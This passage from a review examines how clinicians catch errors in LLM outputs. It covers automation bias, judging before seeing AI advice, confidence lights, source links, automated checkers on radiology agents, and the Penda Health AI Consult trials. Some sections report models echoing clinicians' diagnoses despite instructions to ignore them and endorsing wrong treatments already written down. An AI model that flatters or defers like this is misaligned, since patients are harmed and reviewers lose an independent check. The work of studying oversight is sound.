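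This is stronger evidence than a vignette, but Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* notes that the visits were mostly for simple respiratory and urinary complaints, that the AI made no recommendation in 21 percent of cases because its confidence was too low, and that the judges knew which recommendations came from the AI. The trial by Qazi and colleagues also showed that people with access to advice do not always read it.

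Some facts never reach the AI, however good its questions are. If the lisinopril patient had not noticed the swelling, a clinician in the same room could still have seen it, and a nurse on the telephone might have heard a change in the patient's voice. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) reports a related argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, that clinicians must weigh each patient's circumstances. They give a separate reason for keeping clinicians, which is that clinicians must answer for the outcome. But missing facts justify only some forms of review. A clinician who approves drafts from an inbox reads much the same text the model was given and cannot see the patient's lips. To add information, the clinician has to know the patient already, call them or see them.

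Simulated tests are also too small to rule out rare, severe errors. Even if a system made no dangerous mistakes in 304 cases, its true rate could be as high as about 1 percent, or up to 500 dangerous replies a year in a health system that handles 50,000 messages. The same caution applies to physicians, who make about 12 million wrong diagnoses a year, as Emanuel and Baker-Butler point out. A fair comparison would therefore count severe errors with the AI alone and with a reviewer, in far more cases than any of these tests included.

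Better diagnoses might also fail to improve patients' health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*, Ranji argues that decades of work on hospital quality have shown that measured processes often improve while patients do no better, and he cites a trial in Kenyan clinics as a recent example. The same objection applies to studies that credit human review with better documents or fewer edits.

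### Errors that clinicians and models share

A clinician can catch an AI's mistakes if the two fail on different cases, but will approve them if they fail on the same ones, so accuracy alone cannot show whether they make a good pair. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, October 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how much clinicians' and an LLM's failures overlap before they adopt it.

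Clinicians would first record their diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital would then run a fixed version of the model on the same information and score both against a reference standard. Each case would fall into one of four groups, depending on whether the clinician, the model, both or neither was wrong. The middle column of the table shows an invented example from Amoei and colleagues. The last column adds another, in which an update makes the model more accurate but shifts its errors towards cases that clinicians also get wrong.

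| Per 1,000 cases | Current model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 845 | 885 |
| Only the clinician wrong | 80 | 65 |
| Only the model wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 30 |
| All model errors | 75 | 50 |

With the current model, the clinician is wrong in 9.5 percent of cases and the model in 7.5 percent. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71 percent of cases (9.5 percent of 7.5 percent). Both are actually wrong in 1.5 percent, about twice as many, so they tend to err on the same cases. Working alone, the clinician would still have been right in 60 of the 75 cases the model got wrong, so the detection rate could in principle reach 80 percent. After the update, the clinician would have been right in only 20 of the model's 50 errors, which lowers the maximum to 40 percent.

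The updated model is more accurate on average, but more of its errors are ones the reviewers would also make. Whether the hospital should install it depends on how good its reviewers are. If they corrected every error they would have avoided themselves, and made no right answers wrong, 15 errors would remain with the current model and 30 with the update. If they corrected only half of those errors, 45 would remain with the current model and 40 with the update. The update would then be the better choice, but checking its answers would help very little. Reviewers would fix 10 errors, and if they also made 1 percent of its right answers wrong, they would add nearly as many.

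Real clinicians and models share some errors. In the Madrid trial, physicians often made the same mistake as the copilot even when they could not see its suggestion. Amoei and colleagues cite research on mammograms in which lesions that were hard for radiologists were also hard for AI. They also cite a comparison on 2,133 vignettes, in which LLMs' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from other LLMs' errors. That favours a physician over a second LLM as the checker if both are equally accurate. But such differences cannot be assumed. In a 1986 software experiment, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance.

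Measuring clinicians and the model separately shows only what a check could achieve. Once clinicians see the model's answer, they may adopt its errors, and the size of that effect depends partly on whether the clinician or the model answers first. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit with clinicians using the model. They also propose sending cases where the clinician and model disagree to a second clinician who has seen neither answer, because always deferring to one would discard the independent judgement of the other.

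The proposal is still conceptual, and Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such a four-way count for its own clinicians and a fixed LLM. Sample size is a serious obstacle. As an example, they suggest accepting a model only if the whole confidence interval for shared errors falls below 1.2 times the number expected by chance. At the error rates in their example, even a clinician-model pair with fully independent errors would pass only 3 percent of audits with 1,000 cases and 60 percent of audits with 20,000. They also recommend a stricter limit for cases that could cause serious harm, but if these are about 1 percent of the total, an audit of 1,000 cases would include only about ten. Hospitals with the same model and similar patients could pool their cases, although each would still need to know whether its own clinicians make errors on the same kinds of cases as the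 others' clinicians.

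## Which workflow designs help reviewers catch errors?

No design tested so far makes reviewers reliable, but some help. In one randomised trial, physicians scored higher when a coloured warning light accompanied an LLM's advice. In a simulation, automated checks prevented about a third of serious errors before a reviewer would have seen them. Having reviewers make their own judgement before they see the AI's answer is a popular proposal, but it has weaker support. It helped laypeople choose ingredients but did not help physicians classify heart sounds.

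### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers think for themselves first, for example by having them record a judgement before the AI's answer appears. Medicine already used it in checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They argued that people form a general impression of the AI's competence and rarely weigh each suggestion.

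In an online experiment, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. The forcing designs required participants to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first and then revise it if they wished.

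| Participants | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

The three forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but participants with no AI still did much better on those meals. Across all meals, the designs made almost no difference, which implies that participants did slightly worse with them when the AI was right. The designs did not differ significantly from one another.

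The main drawback is that every draft takes longer to review. Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system most tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose the design its staff preferred could therefore catch fewer errors.

*A human in the loop is not a control*, by the governance writer Neely (2026), describes a less encouraging trial that npj Digital Medicine published on 13 November. An AI helped 48 physicians classify heart sounds while the researchers lowered its reliability from 90 to 60, 50 and finally 0 percent. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81 to about 58 percent.

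In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, so physicians could be correct only by overruling it. They rejected the AI's answers more often than they followed them. Yet only 12.5 percent (six people) reported without prompting that the system had got worse, and only 37.5 percent did so when asked directly. Many were correcting individual answers without concluding that the tool had failed, which gave them no reason to ask anyone to switch it off.

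Physicians who formed their own view before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall. In the last block they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's answer first. Neely gives no confidence interval for that gap, and with 48 physicians, much of it could be due to chance. The researchers also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, real systems seldom fail so abruptly, and 38 percent of the participants were still in training. Still, the result does not support the idea that judging first protects physicians from a failing AI.

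One possible explanation is that a first judgement helps only if it is right and the reviewer is confident enough to keep it. Most people can recognise bread on a plate, but a physician who is unsure about a murmur may abandon a correct answer when the AI disagrees.

### The AI as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's diagnostic analysis either before or after making their own. The system then compared the two analyses, listed where they agreed and disagreed, and criticised each diagnosis. The physicians had an hour for up to six vignettes.

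| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Overall scores did not differ significantly between physicians who saw the AI first and those who answered first (3.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most affect a patient, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher. They also averaged 631 seconds per case, compared with 688 for those who answered first, but this time difference was not significant.

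These results are weak evidence about catching errors, because the AI was usually right and the researchers planted no mistakes. The AI scored 87 percent and the physicians 75, so a design that makes physicians rely more on the AI will tend to raise their scores. The physicians who saw the AI as a second opinion scored that 75 percent on their first answers, before seeing it, so part of their 7-point gain could come from looking at the case twice.

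Asking the clinician first created another problem. The AI tended to repeat the clinician's answer, which may reassure a clinician who is wrong. In 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked whether the AI's list of diagnoses included all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 3 percent of cases when the AI answered first and in 48 percent when the AI was given the physician's diagnoses. Those diagnoses sometimes influenced the AI even when it was instructed to ignore them.

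*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examines how clinicians' input influences LLMs by giving the models a vignette alone, with an expert's assessment, or with a poor one. A fairly simple remedy is for software to save the clinician's judgement and withhold it from the model until the model has answered.

### Confidence signals

Another approach is to tell reviewers which outputs need the most scrutiny. Qazi and colleagues did this in their second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by adding two cues to ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six vignettes. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, shown at the top of the panel. The second was a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. All 72 physicians had training in AI, and half saw the cues.

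According to the trial's registration, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the light's color. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is above that level but below 100 percent, and green only at 100 percent.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9) than a randomly assigned control group that worked on the same flawed advice without them. Because of that control group, this is the strongest trial evidence for any of these designs, but it doesn't show which of the two cues helped. The score also combines all six vignettes, so it doesn't show what physicians did when the light was wrong.

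That could happen more often in a clinic than in the trial. The researchers inserted the errors on purpose, so none of the three rating models had made them. When an LLM makes a mistake of its own, other LLMs are more likely to share it and rate it highly. One of the rating models also supplied the advice, so the light was not a fully independent check.

An error that the light fails to flag can then do more harm than it would have without a light. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and a reviewer without a light catches a third of them, about 17. With a light, the reviewer catches 80 percent of the errors flagged red or orange but only 10 percent of those marked green. If the light flags 30 of the 50 errors, the reviewer catches 26. If it flags only 10, the reviewer catches 12, fewer than with no light. On these invented figures, the light helps only if it flags more than a third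 of the errors. Before relying on a light, a hospital would need to know what share of its tool's actual errors are marked green.

### Explanations

An explanation should help reviewers catch an error if it exposes a faulty step in the AI's reasoning. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or more scans. A control group worked without an LLM. The others received GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes.

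| Format | GPT-4's diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no LLM, in points (95% CI) | Followed GPT-4 when its diagnosis and explanation were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the LLM's errors. The last column only partly supports this. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses much less often than those who saw a list, but about as often as those who saw almost no explanation.

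Some of the 12-point gain also came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step. In an analysis limited to cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. But that analysis excludes the cases where the format could matter most, and a separate one that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favoured step-by-step reasoning.

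The finding about lists has clearer practical value. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete to doctors, so they stop looking for one that is not on it. The list looks like a safeguard because doctors are trained to consider several diagnoses.

Other experiments also give little reason to expect explanations to help reviewers catch errors. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study in which clinicians received advice from a deliberately biased AI. They were right 61.7 percent of the time without explanations and 63.9 percent with them, not a significant improvement. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment on skin conditions with nearly 800 people. Fluent explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21 percent when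 the AI was wrong. The physicians in the experiment did not show this pattern.

### Links from each sentence to its source

For drafted text, a source link may be more useful than an explanation, because it shows the reviewer what to compare. The software links each sentence to its source passage, and the reviewer clicks to see the two side by side. In the lisinopril reply, a link from "20 mg" to a prescription for 10 mg would have exposed the wrong dose in seconds. Links would not have exposed the omission of the swollen lips, because they attach only to sentences that are in the draft.

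Developers build these links in different ways. A model can quote its source as it writes, or a separate program can match the finished text to the record. *LCDS* (2025) describes a system that matches discharge summaries to the record by textual similarity, so that experts can trace and correct each statement. *Toward Complete Hospital Discharge Summarization with Abstract Meaning Representation* (Landes, Rao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a system that selects the summary's sentences by comparing the meaning of passages across a patient's notes, and keeps a link to each source.

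A link to a source helps reviewers only if the linked passage supports the whole sentence. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 LLMs to answer 222 questions from clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0 percent of its claims, but only 37.1 percent of its claims had quotations that supported every detail. Most of its other quotations supported part of the claim. For example, a quotation might confirm that a patient should take a drug but not the dose stated in the same sentence. The best models supported every detail in 72 to 78 percent of their claims.

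Better quotations can fix much of this problem. When Zhang and colleagues searched the same guideline sections again for them, the share of Opus 5's claims that were fully supported rose to 85.1 percent. But a reviewer who checks only that a link exists would see little difference between the two versions.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied how physicians use such sources. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, then saw an LLM's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

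A source can mislead a physician into abandoning a right answer. When the physician was right and the LLM was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to support the LLM's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the physicians rated the sources themselves, so those who already doubted their own answer may have been readier to see support for the LLM's. The experiment also had no group that saw answers without sources, so it cannot show how much the sources contributed to the higher accuracy. Chanda and colleagues warn that a source that is on the right subject but does not prove the claim may be more dangerous than no source.

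### Automated checks before the reviewer

Software can remove some errors before a person sees the output. A rule can check whether a cited report exists, belongs to the right patient and is the latest version. A second LLM can compare the meaning of each statement with the record, for example to detect that a "possible" embolism has become a definite one.

In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of check on six LLM agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task. The agents recorded who had been told about a finding, prepared notes for cancer meetings and updated follow-up appointments, all for fictional patients. In about half the test cases, one document contained a plausible but misleading statement; one letter, for example, put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. The checks ran each time an agent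 tried to write to the record.

| Safeguards | Attempts with a serious error |
|---|---|
| Access permissions only | 19.4% |
| Added: 11 fixed rules | 16.7% |
| Added: rules and an LLM checker | 13.2% |

Together, the rules and the checker reduced serious errors by 6.2 percentage points (confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5). The effect of the rules alone was uncertain. In a smaller test, a larger model did no better as the checker, so buying a stronger checker may not reduce errors further.

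The main drawback is false alarms. With both safeguards in place, the software blocked 595 actions in 546 attempts, and 404 of those blocks were unnecessary, or roughly 12 for each attempt saved from a serious error. In the simulation, the agents responded to blocks by revising their work. Clinicians who had to clear each block themselves might soon learn to dismiss them.

The errors that rules miss are also hard for people to catch. In the cases with a misleading document, 58 percent of the serious false statements that agents wrote cited that document as their source. A rule can confirm that the letter exists and belongs to the patient, but not that its author named the correct side. A reviewer would therefore see a false statement with a genuine source that appears to support it. Physicians in the dermatology experiment most often gave up right answers in this situation. The simulation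 had no human reviewers, so it is unknown how many of these errors they would catch.

Checkers for discharge summaries work similarly. *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* (2025) describes one that breaks a summary into small statements, compares each with the patient's record and labels it supported or not supported. This finds false additions, but finding omissions requires a list of what the summary should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), clinicians define the key facts for a summary, and a panel of LLMs checks whether the summary contains them.

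### Matching review effort to risk

A reviewer who gives every sentence the same attention spends too much time on harmless ones. A simple way to set priorities is to estimate how much harm a minute of checking prevents:

harm prevented per minute = *p* × *d* × *h* / *t*

Here *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer notices, *h* the harm if nobody does, and *t* the minutes the check takes. Suppose a dose is wrong 2 percent of the time and the reviewer notices 90 percent of those errors, while a remark about appetite is wrong 5 percent of the time and the reviewer notices half of those errors. If a wrong dose does 100 times as much harm as a wrong remark and each check takes 15 seconds, checking the dose prevents 72 times as much harm as checking the remark.

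These inputs are invented, and a hospital would have to estimate its own. The ranking is often clear even when the numbers are rough, because harm varies so much between items. Concentrating on fewer items also leaves more time for each one. In the pathology study *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), time pressure appeared to strengthen the AI's influence on the final judgement.

The danger is that someone has to assign the risk before anyone has checked the text. A system that sorted messages by subject might have given the lisinopril message the lightest review. Items rated low-risk therefore still need random checks. The legal scholar Price suggests that experts spot-check medical AI or audit random samples of its work once it is in use, according to a summary in The Regulatory Review. In the Davis pilot, Taylor and colleagues had physicians rate each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could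 cause if uncorrected. A hospital could use the same scale to decide which items to move to a higher tier.

### A worked design for discharge summaries

Suppose the patient with the swollen lips went to hospital with angioedema and is now going home. The ward doctors replaced lisinopril with a different type of blood pressure drug. An LLM drafts the discharge summary for the family doctor and lists lisinopril 10 mg among the medicines to continue. The draft links to the medication list from admission and quotes it exactly, but a note from the next morning records that the doctors stopped the drug. If the family doctor renews the prescription, the swelling could return.

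The hospital could arrange the review as follows. The times are estimates for a fairly simple admission, except where a study supplies them.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor notes the diagnosis, medicine changes and next steps before seeing the draft | 1 minute | Judgement, since trials of judging first disagree |
| Software withholds these notes from the drafting model | None | Small exploratory analysis within a trial |
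| Rules and an LLM checker compare the draft with the record and the doctor's notes | Seconds | Simulation without human reviewers |
| Coloured marks show doubtful statements | None | Randomised trial, but of diagnostic advice |
| The doctor checks about ten critical items against their sources | 2.5 minutes | Judgement |
| The doctor reads the remaining text once | 1 minute | Judgement |
| A second clinician checks one in 20 signed summaries against the full record | About 10 minutes each | Judgement, with the time taken from a study |

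The doctor's notes here give the software an independent statement to compare with the draft. This purpose differs from cognitive forcing, and the notes serve it even if writing them doesn't sharpen the doctor's judgement. The doctor has written "stopped lisinopril" but the draft continues it, so the software marks the line. A fixed rule should also catch the error by comparing the draft with the discharge prescription, which no longer includes the drug.

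The doctor checks five items in full: the main diagnosis, every medicine started, changed or stopped, allergies, pending test results, and follow-up appointments. For medicines, the doctor compares the draft with the current prescription as well as the passage the draft links to. The doctor should edit the text directly rather than ask the LLM to revise it. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors answered 144 patient questions, and giving the LLM instructions took less effort but introduced errors.

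The full check takes about 4.5 minutes before corrections, or 90 minutes a day on a ward with 20 discharges. Published editing times vary widely. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports that editing a draft note took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulation. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* reports 55 seconds to edit an AI-drafted orthopaedic note, compared with 81 seconds to write one. If the ward's doctors already write a summary in four minutes, this design will take them longer, and the hospital would need better summaries to justify it.

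The second clinician would read one signed summary a day, chosen at random. This would take an estimated ten minutes, about as long as physicians took to rate an AI summary of a patient's records in a study described in *Artificial Authority*. An LLM judge took 22 seconds and agreed closely with the physicians on overall quality. It could screen the other 19 summaries, but that agreement does not show that it would detect a drug that should have been stopped.

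Who can stop the process is also a matter of judgement, but that authority should belong to people close to the work. The discharging doctor could discard any draft without giving a reason and use the ordinary template. A pharmacist or nurse who saw a discrepancy could hold a summary until the doctor resolved it. One named clinician per shift could switch off the drafting tool without first asking the supplier or a manager, and would do so if a signed summary continued a drug that the ward had stopped, or if the same serious error appeared in two drafts on one day. Since the physicians in the heart-sound trial rarely noticed that their AI was failing, the software should count these errors and alert that clinician automatically.

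## What happened when clinics used AI advice with real patients?

In clinics, AI advice reduced the errors that physicians later found in patients' records, but a randomised trial with 9,691 patients did not show that patients recovered better. Most of this evidence comes from Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. With its tool, AI Consult, the clinician writes first and an LLM checks the clinician's work, which reverses the usual arrangement.

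Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years, complete a one-year supervised internship and then diagnose and prescribe on their own. They treat every age group and often have no senior colleague to ask.

### The first version

When Penda introduced AI Consult in February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that use of the tool rose from 4 to 47 percent of visits over eight months. Clinicians mainly clicked the button when a case seemed difficult, so the tool could not catch mistakes in cases where they felt sure. They gave a thumbs-up to 99.5 percent of the responses they rated.

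Physicians who reviewed the advice later were more critical. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel examined 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8 percent). Of these recommendations, 67 appeared fully or partly in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, the advice led clinicians to remove or reduce a risk in their original notes. In another 362, clinicians left a risk in place even though the tool had given helpful advice.

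These figures suggest that clinicians were more willing to follow bad advice than good, but part of that pattern may come from how the panel counted. An audit of the 37 most serious cases found that most involved omissions by the AI, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. A clinician could therefore be counted as adopting the advice without changing anything. The trial that compared GPT-4 as a first and second opinion similarly found that the model tended to repeat the diagnoses it was given.

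### How AI Consult reads the record

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with software that runs in the background. Whenever a clinician fills in one of five fields (main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines) and moves on, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's standing instructions describe Penda's clinics, summarise relevant guidelines and give examples of minor and serious problems. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

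- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem. A window opens, and the clinician must acknowledge it before continuing.

After acknowledging a red alert, the clinician can change the decision or keep it. If the lisinopril patient came to a Penda clinic and the clinician recorded the swollen lips but continued the drug, the tool should show red. Without a record of the swelling, the model would have no basis for that alert.

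Penda first tried running the check when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Penda also relaxed the rule for red alerts about gaps in the patient's history because early versions interrupted too often. Missing vital signs still trigger a red alert.

### Fewer errors in the records

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied the new version in 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to it. The analysis covered 57 clinicians with the tool and 49 without. The abstract lists 39,849 visits, but the visits in the two groups add up to 39,579.

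A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows how much less often the physicians found a clinically meaningful error in the AI group. The main study began in March, after a settling-in period in February.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month (95% CI) | Reduction in main study (95% CI) |
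|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Tests | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

These are relative reductions. In absolute terms, AI Consult prevented one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. That implies that, by the panel's standard, diagnostic errors fell from about 35 to 29 percent of visits, and treatment errors from about 57 to 49 percent.

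The panel judged written records, which is a weakness because the tool also prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, the median note had about 600 characters in the AI group and 490 in the other. A clinician who examined a patient just as carefully but recorded more of the examination would receive a better rating, and ratings improved most for history and examination. The panel also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes explain less well. The panel's physicians often disagreed about whether a record contained an error, but they did not know which group each record came from, so their disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one.

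Even when the last response on diagnosis was green, the panel found a diagnostic error in 21 percent of visits, compared with 46 percent when it was red. For treatment errors, the rates were 34 and 68 percent.

Patients did not report a clear benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, 3.8 percent in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only about 39 percent of patients gave this information. Whether patients sought help elsewhere was also a poor guide to the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9 against 12.3 percent). Some may have been satisfied to leave with a prescription.

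Staff filed 12 safety reports, five about patients in the group without the tool and seven about patients in the AI group. Reviewers found no case where the advice caused harm. One patient died in each group. An infant in the AI group had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and the tool produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them, because red alerts did not display reliably in the first weeks.

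OpenAI had a commercial interest in these results because it makes the model. It also funded the study, selected the physicians on the panel and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and ten worked at Penda, which developed the tool with its software supplier. By October 2026 OpenAI was also offering a version of ChatGPT for clinicians, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches Clinician AI as Kenya Studies Show Mixed Results* (2026). Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could affect the main comparison, but an independent trial is better evidence.

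### Coaching and feedback

In the first month, many clinicians left red alerts unresolved. Penda measured this with the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final response in any category was still red. The software also ran in the background for clinicians without the tool and recorded what it would have shown, so Penda could calculate the rate for both groups. At the start it was 35 to 40 percent in each, which meant the alerts were having little effect on what clinicians did.

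Penda's managers read the red alerts, judged most of them sound and changed how they introduced the tool:

- Respected clinicians at each site acted as peer champions, showing colleagues how they used the advice and coaching them individually.
- Managers told each clinician their own left-in-red rate and how it compared with their peers' rates. Many were surprised.
- Penda publicly recognised clinicians and clinics that used the tool well.
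- Clinicians who usually wrote their notes after the patient had gone to the pharmacy learned to write them during the visit, while they could still act on an alert.

The rate in the AI group then fell to 20 percent, while it stayed at about 40 percent in the other group. Clinicians in the AI group also began to avoid triggering red alerts. The share of their visits with an initial red response fell from 45 to 35 percent, while the other group's share hardly changed. The least responsive tenth of clinicians improved at first and then slipped back.

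The underlying model was the same throughout, so a better LLM did not cause these changes in behaviour. But they cannot all be attributed to coaching. During the first month Penda also revised the instructions, made red alerts more reliable and cut the average response time to under three seconds. It introduced the coaching everywhere at about the same time, so no group had the faster software without the coaching. The improvement in the panel's ratings is also less certain than it appears in the table. By a rough calculation from the confidence intervals, the gain between the two periods is not statistically significant for either diagnosis or treatment.

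Ranking clinicians by their alert rate carries a further risk, because they can lower it either by treating patients better or by learning which phrases avoid alerts. Penda would need to keep checking a sample of records by hand to tell the two apart.

### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

Four days after that study ended, a separate team began a trial to test whether patients did better with AI advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which ran at all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. Researchers from the KEMRI-Wellcome Trust programme in Nairobi led it, working with colleagues in Britain and at the health organisation PATH. Three of the authors worked at Penda. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial and PATH sponsored it, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical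 support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

The team randomly assigned clinicians rather than individual patients (a cluster-randomised trial), with 52 clinical officers using AI Consult and 51 working without it. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and family physicians who did not know which group each patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failure.

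| Outcome | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median consultation | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The tool had no statistically significant effect on treatment failure. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher (P = 0.13). Before adjustment, the failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. The adjustment probably matters so much because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23 percent of the patients in the AI group but only 9 percent of those in the other group.

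The trial does not rule out an effect from the tool. The researchers planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2 to 1 percent. Their best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They call any benefit "probably modest", but five per 1,000 would be about a quarter of all failures.

As in the earlier study, reviewers gave better ratings to the records of clinicians who had the tool. In a sample of 2,000 visits, their odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness of the notes. But clinicians with and without the tool did not clearly differ in whether they prescribed antibiotics correctly or recognised high blood pressure and malnutrition.

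Reviewers also examined 1,000 serious warnings ("red alerts") from the trial and judged 92 percent of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in 195 cases, partly followed it in 573 and disregarded it in 232. Reviewers considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 cases. Unlike Penda's earlier roll-out, the trial offered no extra incentives for using the tool, so it provides little evidence of what the software could achieve with sustained coaching.

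Earlier use of AI Consult may also have narrowed the gap. Some clinicians in the comparison group had probably used a previous version, and if they learned from it, their patients would have benefited too.

Two weeks may be too short to observe some benefits. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer named Njeri who credits the tool with helping to find an infant's heart defect. The infant was referred to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. Without the referral, the child would have gone home and might well not have counted as a treatment failure by day 14.

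### Looking for copied text in China

Another live trial examined whether physicians simply adopt what an AI writes. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested PreA, a chatbot that interviews patients before they see a specialist. The trial included 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Patients talked to PreA for about three and a half minutes. It then produced a referral report with their history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. Specialists read the report for an average of 15 seconds.

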